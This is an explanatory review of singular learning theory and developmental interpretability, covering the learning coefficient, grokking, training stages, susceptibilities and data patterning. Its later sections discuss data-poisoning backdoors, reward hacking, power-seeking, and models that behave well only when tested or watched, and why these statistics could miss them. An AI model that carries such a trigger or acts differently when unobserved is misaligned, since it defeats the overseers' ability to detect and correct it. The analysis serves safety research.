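In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly improves. Cullen and colleagues studied this in networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. They describe it as a move between two regions that both fit the training data. In the first, the network has memorised the examples, and in the second, it has learned the rule. In their account, λ determines which region the posterior favours, while the training dynamics determine when the network moves.

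Their networks have one hidden layer of K neurons, and each neuron squares its input. This makes it possible to derive λ exactly under certain assumptions. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. Rescaling uses up one direction, so each neuron has 3p − 1 that matter. For a typical solution that uses all its neurons, and a network that isn't too wide,

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

In experiments, the λ of the trained network did grow linearly with both K and p.

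However, the formulas do not show that λ falls during grokking. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, they give a λ of 80,896 for the generalising solution and between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising one. These figures aren't really comparable, because the memorising formula assumes that the input weights stay frozen at their random starting values and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct neurons than it has, but it would have to use fewer than 344 of its 1,024 for λ to drop below the top of the memorising range.

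The evidence for a fall in λ is therefore experimental. Cullen and colleagues trained a network of this size from 100 random starting points. On average, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on new data climbed, while accuracy on the training data barely changed. They calculated λ from the training data alone, so it provided information about generalisation that the training loss did not. An older measure, the average curvature of the loss, did about as well during the transition. The two measures differed only afterwards, when λ continued to fall and the curvature began to rise.

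In the toy model λ rose at each transition, but during grokking it fell. If the generalising region has a lower λ and fits the data no worse, then by the leading terms of the formula its free energy is lower at every large n. A Bayesian learner with enough data would therefore have favoured the generalising region from the start, and the long delay in grokking comes from gradient descent.

### Same data, different optimiser

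The posterior depends on the model, the prior and the data. Changing the learning rate changes the solution that training finds, but not the posterior. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on a standard set of small photographs, with five runs for each setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all lowered the estimated λ and improved accuracy on new images, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The result supports using λ as a measure of simplicity, since low values went with good generalisation. But no one could have predicted it from the theorems, because nothing in them corresponds to a learning rate.

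Shirodkar found a much larger difference between optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into steps. The networks were single-block transformers trained to add modulo 113, and all reached at least 98% accuracy on held-out examples. Shirodkar looked for dead directions, along which the weights can move a little with almost no effect. A dead direction has order k if the loss rises as the 2k-th power of the distance moved, and on its own it contributes 1/(2k) to λ. Plain SGD and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, both produced dead directions of order 3, but the estimated λ in the feedforward part of the network differed between them by a factor of 33.

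| Optimiser | Order of the dead direction | λ of the feedforward part | λ of the attention part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3 | 756 | 624 |
| AdamW | 3 | 23 | 352 |
| AdamW, matched hyperparameters | 3 | 55 | 634 |

These are medians of three runs. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser, because the SGD runs had no weight decay. Weight decay steadily pulls the weights toward zero, much like a prior that favours small weights, so some of the gap could have a Bayesian explanation. With matched hyperparameters, the factor drops from 33 to 14 in the feedforward part, and the difference in the attention part almost disappears. The table does establish that the order of one dead direction is a poor guide to the λ of a whole block, because λ also depends on how many such directions there are and how they combine.

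In a smaller experiment in the same paper, which is a cleaner test, Shirodkar trained a network with 64 hidden neurons to imitate one with 4, using weight decay throughout. Without noise in the data, SGD and AdamW both shut down spare neurons completely. With noise, SGD still did, but under AdamW the spare neurons fitted the noise and none shut down. Knowing only the model and the data would therefore not have been enough to predict which structure would form.

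### Vaintrob's objection

Vaintrob doubts that Watanabe's formulas describe realistic networks, even when the learning is Bayesian. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the theorems are correct for a fixed network with unlimited data, but Vaintrob calls this argument "true but boring" for realistic models. In the worst case, a mathematical guarantee that the formulas' predictions hold requires a number of examples that is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. If that power were only a half, a network with a million parameters would need about e¹⁰⁰⁰ examples, a number with 435 digits.

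The singularity also has to be exact. Suppose the true loss is w₁²w₂² + δ(w₁² + w₂²), with δ equal to one millionth. The small δ term makes the minimum regular, so λ is 1 instead of 1/2. But with 100,000 examples, the settings that fit well still form almost the same cross as they would without that term. They form a disc, as the theorem predicts, only once there are far more than a trillion examples. For any realistic amount of data, the exact λ would be misleading, and the λ of the idealised loss, which omits the δ term, would be the useful one. There is no general theorem for when such an idealisation is safe.

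Vaintrob gives two cases in which it fails. One is modular addition with a squared-error loss, the task that Cullen and colleagues studied. According to an analysis using mean-field theory, a method from physics for systems with many similar parts, each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from a shared distribution, and the network gets the right answer by averaging over many neurons. No singularity dominates the free energy. Each neuron contributes a roughly fixed amount, so complexity should grow in proportion to width. The formula of Cullen and colleagues predicts the same growth, so their finding that λ grows with width fits both explanations.

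The other case is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two thinner ones. Watanabe's theory makes a precise prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real networks, the singular values tend to decrease gradually. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero gives the wrong free energy, and even the wrong rate at which it grows with n, but does not set out the full calculation.

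Vaintrob also concedes that the worst case may be far too pessimistic. Theory often allows exponentially long waits in complex systems that settle quickly in practice. The results on deep linear networks support this, since the estimates were accurate for 100 million parameters with only a million examples. But those networks had exact singularities by construction, so the results don't address the point about idealisation.

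Vaintrob does not want researchers to stop measuring λ, either. Physicists would recognise the estimated quantity as a heat capacity, which can be informative whether or not a singularity explains it. Vaintrob admires much of Timaeus's experimental work but would prefer to describe it in the language of thermodynamics.

### What carries over to trained networks

| Basis | Claims |
|---|---|
| Theorem | Where the loss is analytic, a minimum has a learning coefficient however the weights got there, and a smooth change of coordinates leaves it the same |
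| Experiment | Samplers recover λ in deep linear networks. In a toy model, training pauses at the same kinds of solution that dominate the posterior. Estimated λ falls during grokking on modular addition |
| Analogy | Training ends up where the free energy is lowest. The formula λ/n gives the error of a network trained by SGD. Sudden changes in training are phase transitions of the posterior |

The argument about misaligned shortcuts depends on the inequality in the last row, which describes when a Bayesian learner would abandon the shortcut. The pentagon runs show that gradient descent can stay in the simpler region after the posterior has left it, so a developer could collect more data than the inequality requires and still end up with the shortcut. Grokking shows that a network can also spend a long time in a region that the posterior would not favour at all. Anyone who uses λ to predict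 the result of a training run therefore has to test the prediction with that run's optimiser and settings.

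## What has developmental interpretability shown about training, and how strong is the evidence?

Developmental interpretability has shown that small networks tend to acquire recognisable structures in a repeatable order, and that measurements from singular learning theory often change as those structures form. Most of the evidence comes from observing typical training runs and interpreting them afterwards. In a few experiments, researchers used the measurements to predict how changing the training data would affect a network, then retrained it to test the prediction. The largest network they retrained had 15 million parameters, and none of these experiments involved deception or any other dangerous behaviour.

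### Stages in two small transformers

The basic experiment is to train a network, estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many checkpoints, and look for other changes that coincide with changes in the LLC. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues did this with two transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). One was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens (words or fragments of words) to later ones. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each input listed several (x, y) pairs that followed one linear rule plus noise, and the network had to predict y for a new x.

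They divided each run into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve, and then searched for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure within each stage. In the language model they found these:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The network learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use each token's position |
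| 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads began to attend strongly to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the network began to use earlier text to predict later text |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The boundaries between these stages were not clearly visible in the loss. By the end of the first stage, the network's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible predictions based on the current token alone.

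The regression network first learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, which is the best guess without them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. From then until step 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, which are rare. This result comes closest to a safety concern, because the average loss improved despite that decline. The network's LLC fell over the same period, but a fall in the LLC doesn't show what has gone wrong. Hoogland and colleagues found the fragility by testing the network on large inputs.

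The stages were fairly consistent across training runs. Hoogland and colleagues compared five runs in each setting, with different random starting weights and data order. All five regression runs went through the same five stages. All five language runs went through the first four, and in three of them the last stage split further. Older measures based on the curvature of the loss revealed only one of the regression network's four stage boundaries. But the number of stages depends on choices such as how much to smooth the LLC curve and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau.

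The connection to Watanabe's theory is weaker than the consistency suggests. The LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. The estimator gives stable values anyway if the pull toward the current weights is strong enough, but nobody has a theoretical explanation for this. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues also multiplied the loss in the sampler by only about 22, the theory's value for a data set of 100 examples. The theory's standard example of a transition is a move to a solution with lower loss and a higher coefficient, so it doesn't explain the stages in which the LLC fell, which Hoogland and colleagues leave as an open problem. They call the two networks case studies and say that future work should try to establish a causal link between the geometry and the structures.

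### Following one attention head at a time

A single LLC for a whole network cannot show which part is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures the LLC of one attention head by freezing all the other weights. The method can also calculate the loss on different data, such as computer code, to see how much of the head's information concerns that kind of data.

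They applied both versions to the same 3-million-parameter language model, which has 16 heads. They tracked each head's LLC over training, and a standard clustering algorithm that used only these curves grouped together heads that do the same job. Wang and colleagues had identified the jobs separately, by looking at which tokens each head attends to and what goes wrong without it. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, had a low LLC, and heads that had memorised many common phrases had a high one. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a measure of complexity. However, the sample is only eight curves per layer, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye.

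Wang and colleagues also predicted that the induction heads would have a higher LLC on code than on general text, because programs constantly repeat names and syntax, and that the memorising heads would have a lower one, because many memorised phrases matter less in code. The measurements matched both predictions. Two induction heads that had looked nearly identical on general text also differed on code, where one had a much higher LLC. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head specialised in patterns typical of code. When they removed each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most without this one did involve more punctuation and special characters.

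The most impressive result is a previously unidentified circuit. Wang and colleagues measured each head's LLC on predictions generated by a one-layer network, which can only learn simple phrases. From about the third stage onward, this LLC fell relative to the LLC on real text, which suggested that the heads were losing some of their information about simple phrases. Some of the largest falls were in first-layer memorising heads, which was puzzling because they mainly handled phrases throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads had begun to pass information to second-layer heads that handle more complicated phrases.

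They tested this guess on a second-layer head that helps to close brackets. Cutting off only the information it received from the first-layer memorising heads raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when the LLC curves had suggested a change of role. For brackets without nesting, the effect had mostly disappeared by the end of training. A separate calculation from the weights also showed that the two groups of heads became more closely connected during the fourth stage. The researchers had based their guess on the LLC, and both checks, which used other methods, were consistent with it.

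Other tools would have revealed some of this with less computation. One replaces a head's output with its output on a different input and measures how much the loss rises. At the end of training, this test and a measure of curvature both ranked the heads in almost the same order as the LLC did. The LLC curves were most useful for following the heads over time, and Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone.

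Three further training runs gave broadly similar results. The groups from the original run mostly carried over, although a few heads ended up in the wrong group. Two of the four runs developed only one induction head instead of two. Some runs had no third stage, although it appeared in all five runs that Hoogland and colleagues compared. The sequence in the table is therefore typical of this network, but individual runs can depart from it.

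### Susceptibilities

Researchers using the refined LLC have to decide in advance which kinds of data to compare. A susceptibility instead measures a component's response to one token in one context, so researchers can calculate it for hundreds of thousands of tokens and then look for patterns. Baker and colleagues introduced the method for language models in *Structural Inference* (2025). The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to an external field.

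For a component C and a token y that follows the context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[ φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w) ]

where L(w) is the average loss, ℓ(w) is the loss on that one token, and φ(w) is the rise in average loss when only C's weights move away from their trained values. The covariance is over weights near the trained ones. To estimate it, researchers

1. run the noisy sampler used for the LLC, letting only C's weights move;
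2. record, for each sample, how far the average loss has risen and how far the token's loss is above or below the average loss;
3. calculate the covariance between these two numbers and reverse its sign.

Suppose C has a single weight w, whose best value is zero, and the data contain two equally common tokens with losses 3w² and w². The average loss is 2w². Whenever noise pushes w away from zero, the loss on the first token rises by more than the average, so that token's covariance is positive and its susceptibility is negative. If the first token became more common, w would stay closer to zero, and the negative susceptibility measures the strength of this effect. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of a small change in the data without making it, though the estimate may be wrong for large changes.

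In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used this method on Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text, including legal documents, scientific papers and code, and calculated each token's susceptibility for every attention head. They then linked tokens with similar susceptibilities and searched for groups with many links between their members and few to other tokens. They found 510 such groups, which a language model labelled and people reviewed. In a random sample of 30, most groups had a single theme that covered more than 90% of their members.

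The groups reflect a token's role in its context as well as which token it is. An asterisk used for multiplication and one that marks italics belong to different groups, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a group when they follow a subject. About half the groups (259 of 510) also matched a feature found with sparse coding, an unrelated method, although those features came from a different model with 70 million parameters. This agreement makes it less likely that the groups are an artefact of one technique.

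Gordon and colleagues also explain the groups mathematically. They break the statistics of the text down into basic patterns and show that a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the network's responses to those patterns, with weights that depend only on the data. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, and so have similar susceptibilities. But calculating the patterns in real text would require knowing the probability of every possible continuation of every context, so the explanation for any particular group remains a hypothesis.

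The method is harder to use on larger networks. Gordon and colleagues measured responses in models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and tokens from the original groups still tended to lie close together. But when they searched those models for groups from scratch, they found only 241–358. Larger models presumably respond to more patterns, so the drop may well be a limitation of the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder and distances noisier as the number of weights grows, and that responses to additional patterns may blur the groups. They noted in January 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated susceptibility analysis at frontier scale.

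These findings describe fully trained networks, and the researchers interpreted the groups after finding them. Most of the groups concern grammar, punctuation, mathematics or code. It is encouraging that an automatic search finds so many recognisable groups, but finding a group for closing quotation marks is weak evidence that the method would find a structure for deceiving people.

### How the influence of data changes during training

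Susceptibilities belong to a wider family of methods for tracing a network's behaviour to its data. Another method in this family, the influence function, estimates how much one training example affects a network's prediction on another example. In a recent Bayesian version, researchers calculate a covariance over weights sampled near a checkpoint, much as they do for susceptibilities. The estimate therefore applies to that checkpoint. An example that matters a great deal early in training may hardly matter at the end, so calculating influence only for the finished network could miss data that shaped it earlier.

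Some evidence suggests that responses to data do change in this way. Gordon and colleagues report that, in the 3-million-parameter language model, responses to patterns such as repeated phrases start small and grow quickly as the network develops. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of direction. In a network trained to simulate particles falling and colliding in a box, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network began to handle collisions. As with the stages in the language model, this timing doesn't establish what caused what.

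In their other experiment, which included a test, they trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to generate 16-by-16 grids of filled and empty squares. In every training grid, a connected path of filled squares ran from the bottom row to the top, a property called percolation. A density parameter between 0.35 and 0.6 controlled how many squares were filled.

Hitchcock and colleagues measured how the network's loss would respond to a change in density. The result for whole grids mainly reflected how well the network had adjusted to the range of densities. They then considered only critical squares, which must be filled for the grid to percolate, given the squares the network has already seen. For these squares, the susceptibilities suggested that sparse grids gave the network more opportunity to improve by learning about percolation. This is plausible because a path often exists by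 chance in a dense grid.

They therefore predicted that a network would learn percolation faster if more of its training grids were sparse. They retrained the network on data sets skewed toward low or high densities, and measured how far up the grid its largest connected clusters reached. The networks trained on sparser grids did learn faster. The measurement had helped the researchers predict which data would speed up learning before they tried it, in a setting where the prediction was easy to check.

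### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet turn this kind of advice into a general method called patterning. They choose the structure they want a network to have, then calculate what training data would produce it. This is the reverse of interpretability, which starts with a trained network and tries to find its structure.

Let dh be a list of small changes to the weights of training examples, and dμ the resulting changes in several measurements of the network's structure. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each measurement and a column for each example, then approximately

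dμ = χ · dh

To get a desired dμ, Wang and Murfet invert the relation:

dh = χ⁺ · dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. If no available change in the data affects a measurement, the method cannot control it.

Their first experiment concerned the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. Earlier work had found that one direction in the table of susceptibilities separated this circuit from the rest of the network. Wang and Murfet scored training tokens by their position along that direction. They then trained 16 new networks, multiplying the loss on the tokens most closely tied to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four random starting points for each multiplier.

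| Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads formed |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | The circuit formed earlier |
| 4 | The circuit formed earlier, often with three induction heads |

The effects were in the predicted direction, and they are causal evidence because the researchers changed the data themselves. The result is not very surprising, since a network is unlikely to develop a circuit for repeated phrases if its mistakes on them don't affect training. Filtering out repeated phrases might have worked as well. Training without the induction tokens also had side effects on the network's responses to numbers, word endings and opening brackets, and ordinary training gave the lowest loss on the original data.

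The second experiment is a harder test. It used the bracket task, where checking the nesting and merely counting both fit all the training data. Wang and Murfet wanted to influence which rule a network learned without adding any string on which the two disagree. They compared three networks that had learned the nesting rule with three that had learned to count, all previously trained by other researchers. When the losses are equal, the free energy formula favours the solution with the lower LLC, so for each of 1,024 training strings, they measured how much extra weight on the string would raise each solution's LLC.

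Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and the susceptibilities suggested that adding them to the training data would make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and adding them was expected to make the counting rule more complex. Both rules reject all of these strings. Wang and Murfet replaced some of the incorrect strings in the training data with one kind or the other and trained 100 networks on each data set. They then tested the networks on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, where a perfect nesting rule scores 1 and a pure counting rule scores 0.

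| Training data | Average score of 100 networks |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

Both changes were in the predicted direction, and the "almost nested" strings led all 100 networks to count. This is the programme's strongest result so far because it involves many networks and a measurable difference in how they generalise, and because the researchers derived the intervention from the theory instead of finding it by trial and error.

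The results supported the explanation less well than the prediction. Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the new data. As expected, "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the nesting rule and had almost no effect on the counting rule. "Almost equal" strings should have raised the LLC of the counting rule, but they lowered the LLCs of both rules, with a larger drop for the nesting rule. The difference between the two LLCs still changed in the predicted direction, so the intervention worked, but not for the reason that had motivated it. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation.

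The method made every network rely on counting brackets, but it was much less successful at getting networks to check them properly. This matters for safety because counting would be the shortcut to avoid if the goal were a program that checks brackets properly. The method also required comparing existing networks that had learned each rule, so a developer worried about a misaligned solution that has never appeared would have nothing to measure.

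Another obstacle is that calculating susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the original network. Wang and Murfet expect the method to scale well, because the computation needed for training rises roughly with the square of a network's size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed set of tokens rises only in proportion to the network's size. But the induction experiment needed a score for every token in the new training data, and larger networks train on more tokens. For experiments like this, they suggest training a second model to predict the scores.

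### Reinforcement learning

Watanabe's original theorems don't cover reinforcement learning, which companies use to train assistants and agents. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026). They replaced the loss with regret, which is how far the rewards from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) fall short of the best achievable.

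According to Wang and Murfet, the main lesson is that a Bayesian learner can prefer a simple policy with higher regret to a complicated one with lower regret. They apply this to a well-known kind of failure, in which an agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that is often in the corner. The agent may learn to go to the corner, because that is simpler than finding the cheese and usually works. They suggest that the same preference might make networks seek power, since acquiring resources is useful in many situations and may be simpler to represent than a policy tailored to each task. It could also explain why a model that scores answers comes to favour long ones.

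Power-seeking and reward hacking are the kinds of behaviour that alignment researchers worry about most, but Wang and Murfet offer only hypotheses about them and describe their proposals as prospective. Testing one would require measuring the complexity of both the intended policy and the unwanted one, then showing that changing the complexity changes how often training produces each. The bracket experiment did this for two simple rules.

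### How the evidence compares with other work on training

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a large review of mechanistic interpretability, gives an outside assessment. It reports that changes in the LLC coincide with identifiable events in training, but that the evidence is "largely retrospective". Researchers detect a transition after training has finished and match it to something they already know about. According to the review, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

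The experiments differ in how much the researchers committed to in advance:

| Experiment | Networks | Prediction made before the result | Tested by retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages in two transformers | 5 runs of each | None about when stages would occur or what they would contain | No |
| LLCs of attention heads | 1 run in detail, 3 more for comparison | Which heads would have a higher LLC on code | No, but tested by removing heads |
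| Groups of tokens | Pythia-14M, compared with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters | None about which groups would appear | No |
| Percolation | 15-million-parameter transformer | Sparser grids would speed up learning | Yes |
| Induction circuit | 16 new runs | More weight on certain tokens would strengthen the circuit | Yes |
| Bracket rules | 100 new runs on each of 3 data sets | Which rule each data set would favour | Yes |

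The last three rows show that researchers can sometimes predict how a change in the data will affect a network. This doesn't contradict the review, because an evaluator using the LLC as an alarm needs to know what a change in the curve means during training.

Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads of the future induction circuit began working together in the second stage, before any measurable change in the network's outputs or in what the heads attended to. In principle, that would be early warning, but they knew which heads to examine because they had seen which ones later became induction heads. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence for early warning in interpretability has this weakness, whatever measurement it uses. They also point out that a sudden change in a network's performance can be the sum of gradual changes in many heads, in which case there may be no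 single component in which to detect the change.

Researchers who did not use singular learning theory have also produced causal evidence. One group changed the architecture of small transformers so that the induction circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer networks then learned from context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper networks developed the ability earlier. This is direct evidence that the circuit produces the ability. Another group removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and later training could not easily teach it to them. This experiment is closer to safety concerns because it targeted a dangerous capability, and its models were about 2,000 times the size of the one in the induction experiment.

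Filtering works when people know which data to remove. Patterning could be more useful for a tendency such as deception, which may not come from any obvious set of documents, but nobody has shown that patterning can find the data responsible. Either method can also affect more than its target. The review describes a case in which deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the information that remained. In a milder case, Wang and Murfet found that suppressing the induction circuit changed how their network responded to numbers.

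## Can these statistics rule out a rare or hidden failure?

These statistics cannot rule out a rare or hidden failure. A low average error limits how common failures can be on inputs like those in the training data, but it still allows some, and it sets no limit on failures that the training data never provoke. Two calculations, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any published experiment, give a sense of scale. Both treat Watanabe's large-sample formulas as exact, which favors the theory.

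### Thousands of failures behind a small average

If a network with a learning coefficient λ of 5,000 learns from n = 1 billion examples, the generalisation formula gives an expected error on a new input of λ/n, or 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats. The error on a single input is the divergence between the correct distribution of answers and the network's own, so it is never negative. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity that averages A can reach t in at most a fraction A/t of cases, so at most 5 in a million inputs can have an error of 1 nat or more.

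If an input has one right answer, an error of 1 nat means the network gives that answer a probability of 37%. Larger errors have to be rarer, but only slightly.

| Error on an input | Probability given to the right answer | Largest possible share of inputs | Failures allowed in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 37% | 5 in a million | 5,000 |
| 4.6 nats | 1% | 1.1 in a million | 1,100 |
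| 13.8 nats | One in a million | 0.36 in a million | 360 |

These are ceilings, and the true number of failures could be zero. But a network at the ceiling would have the same average error as one that spread its error evenly and never failed badly. A developer would need 5 trillion examples to lower the ceiling for 1-nat errors to one in a billion queries, if λ stayed at 5,000. The formula also averages over data sets, so by the same inequality, up to one data set in ten could produce a network with ten times the average error.

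All of this assumes that queries are drawn at random from the training distribution, but an adversary would look for inputs that fail. If the failure rate were at the ceiling, someone trying random inputs would need about 200,000 attempts on average to find a failure, and could then use it repeatedly. A directed search would probably be faster. An attacker can also try inputs that the training distribution never produces, for which the formula gives no ceiling.

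### How little a rare trigger affects the posterior

The other calculation asks which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. One is clean. The other matches it except on a fraction p of inputs, where it fails and its loss is higher by d. By the free energy formula, leaving out the smaller terms, the log of the posterior odds on the clean solution is

n p d + (λ_flawed − λ_clean) · log n

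On average, n p training examples expose the flaw, and each adds d nats of evidence against the flawed solution. Suppose n is a million, p is one in a billion and d is 5. The expected evidence is then 0.005 nats, which shifts the odds by half a percent. The data set has a 99.9% chance of containing no examples that expose the flaw.

Complexity therefore decides. The logarithm of a million is 13.8, so a difference of 2 in λ contributes 27.6 nats, or odds of 10¹² to 1. Those odds favour the clean solution if it is the simpler one, and the flawed solution if that is simpler. For the data to outweigh a flawed solution that is simpler by 2, p would have to exceed about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. With other values of p, the same flawed solution dominates until the data set reaches these sizes:

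| Share of inputs that expose the flaw | Examples needed | Exposing examples expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,200 | 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 million | 6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9.2 billion | 9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 12 trillion | 12 |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

Murfet and Troiani make the general point that a wrong computer program that fits well on average and has a low learning coefficient can dominate the posterior when the number of examples, n, is small to moderate, even though it no longer does as n goes to infinity. If only one input in a trillion exposes the flaw, the wrong program can dominate up to 12 trillion examples.

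The last column of the table is more encouraging. The number of exposing examples needed hardly rises as the flaw gets rarer, so a developer who knew the trigger could correct the problem by adding a dozen examples of it. Without knowing the trigger, the developer would have to wait for such examples to turn up by chance.

Experiments on language models also suggest that the number of relevant examples matters more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on data that included planted documents meant to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

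The free energy formula has a similar feature, because the data enter through n p, and log n grows very slowly. If the smallest model's data set held about 10 billion tokens, making it 22 times larger would raise log n by only 13%. The comparison is loose because gradient descent trained these models, a larger model may have different learning coefficients, and the planted documents rewarded the flaw instead of exposing it. But the experiment shows that training can install a failure that the average loss would hardly reveal. If the loss on 0.00016% of tokens changed by 5 nats, the average would change by 8 millionths of a nat.

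### Is the flawed solution simpler?

A backdoor seems to need extra machinery, since the network has to recognise a trigger and then behave differently. If that machinery raised λ by 2, the second calculation's odds of 10¹² to 1 would favour the clean network, and Bayesian learning would almost never produce a backdoor by accident.

This is plausible for some backdoors, but it doesn't hold for misalignment in general. A misaligned solution can be simpler because it leaves something out, as with the agent that heads for the corner instead of finding the cheese. In a similar example from Levine, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The agent learned to move right, and it still did so when they moved the coin.

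Levine turns this example into an open problem that shows how little anyone can predict. In this version, the game is one-dimensional and the coin's position is random in a small fraction of the training episodes. The problem is to determine how likely a two-layer network is to follow "move right" instead of "go to the coin" when the two rules disagree. For linear policies, a theorem gives the answer, which depends on how the inputs are encoded and not on the random starting weights. For ordinary networks of finite width, the problem is open for any fraction of random-coin episodes, even with only two hidden neurons.

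Intuition is also unreliable for judging which solution has the lower λ. Murfet told Filan in episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the learning coefficient is "not even like description length". The two agree when the loss is a simple sum of squares, but they differ in noisy versions of a Turing machine, where the posterior somewhat favors programs that tolerate errors. A short program is of little use if one error ruins the result, so a longer program with some redundancy can have the lower coefficient. Murfet speculated that something similar might explain backup heads in language models, which take over when another attention head stops working.

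If that is right, describing a hidden failure in words and counting the conditions can't settle whether it is simpler. Researchers would have to measure λ for both solutions, which requires an example of each. The odds also apply to the posterior, not to a training run. Murfet said that "we are just quite in the dark" about the biases of stochastic gradient descent.

### Failures that the data never provoke

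When p is zero, the data term vanishes and the two solutions have the same loss. According to Wang and Murfet, the learning coefficient then determines which one the posterior favours. More data of the same kind strengthen that preference. If the learning coefficients differ by 2, the odds in favour of the simpler solution are 10¹² to 1 at a million examples and 10¹⁸ to 1 at a billion. Levine writes that nothing in the theory implies that the selected solution is the one the designer intended.

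A model with two weights shows how these statistics can miss a failure entirely. Suppose the model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The data determine a, but the loss is the same for every value of b, and the local learning coefficient is always 1/2. The posterior for b is the same as the prior. Gradient descent leaves b at its starting value, unless weight decay pulls it toward zero. The susceptibility of b is zero, even for an input where x₂ is 1, because changing b never changes the average loss. Now suppose x₂ is 1 whenever nobody is watching. None of these statistics can distinguish a harmless model with b = 0 from a possibly catastrophic one with b = 100.

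In real networks, the same weights handle many inputs. A circuit that has to stay inactive throughout training may therefore constrain some of the weights around it, since a small change to them could activate it and raise the loss. This constraint might increase the local learning coefficient, but a higher coefficient would not show what the circuit does, and many harmless structures would increase it too.

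The most serious case of this kind is Kosoy's example of a model that behaves well only when somebody is testing it. The ceiling from Markov's inequality holds only for inputs from the training distribution, so it doesn't apply to the model's failures in use. Collecting more data under observation doesn't help either. Researchers could estimate the learning coefficient on other data, but the data would have to include an input that makes the model behave as it does when nobody is testing it. If they had such an input, they could just run the model on it and check its behavior directly.

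Alignment could also fail on unfamiliar inputs without any hidden trigger. Murfet described this possibility to Filan, drawing on an argument by Nate Soares of MIRI. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain many observations, so a network may learn them deeply. The patterns engineers add to make a model behave well may be shallower, and these shallow structures may break when the inputs change, while the model's capabilities survive. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to evidence that current safety training is easy to undo, which suggests it leaves shallow structures. They also warn that pruning and other compression, used to fit models onto small devices, give up some accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

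A measure of how well each structure persists when the data change would address this directly. Murfet thinks the theory could eventually supply one, but said in 2024 that it did not yet. The learning coefficient instead describes how the loss responds when the weights change and the data stay the same.

### Must dangerous structure form in a detectable transition?

Researchers might still catch a failure as it forms during training, even if these statistics would miss it in the finished network. The most ambitious version of this hope is that no dangerous structure can form without a detectable transition. If true, that would be a much stronger basis for safety than any average, because it would cover every dangerous structure.

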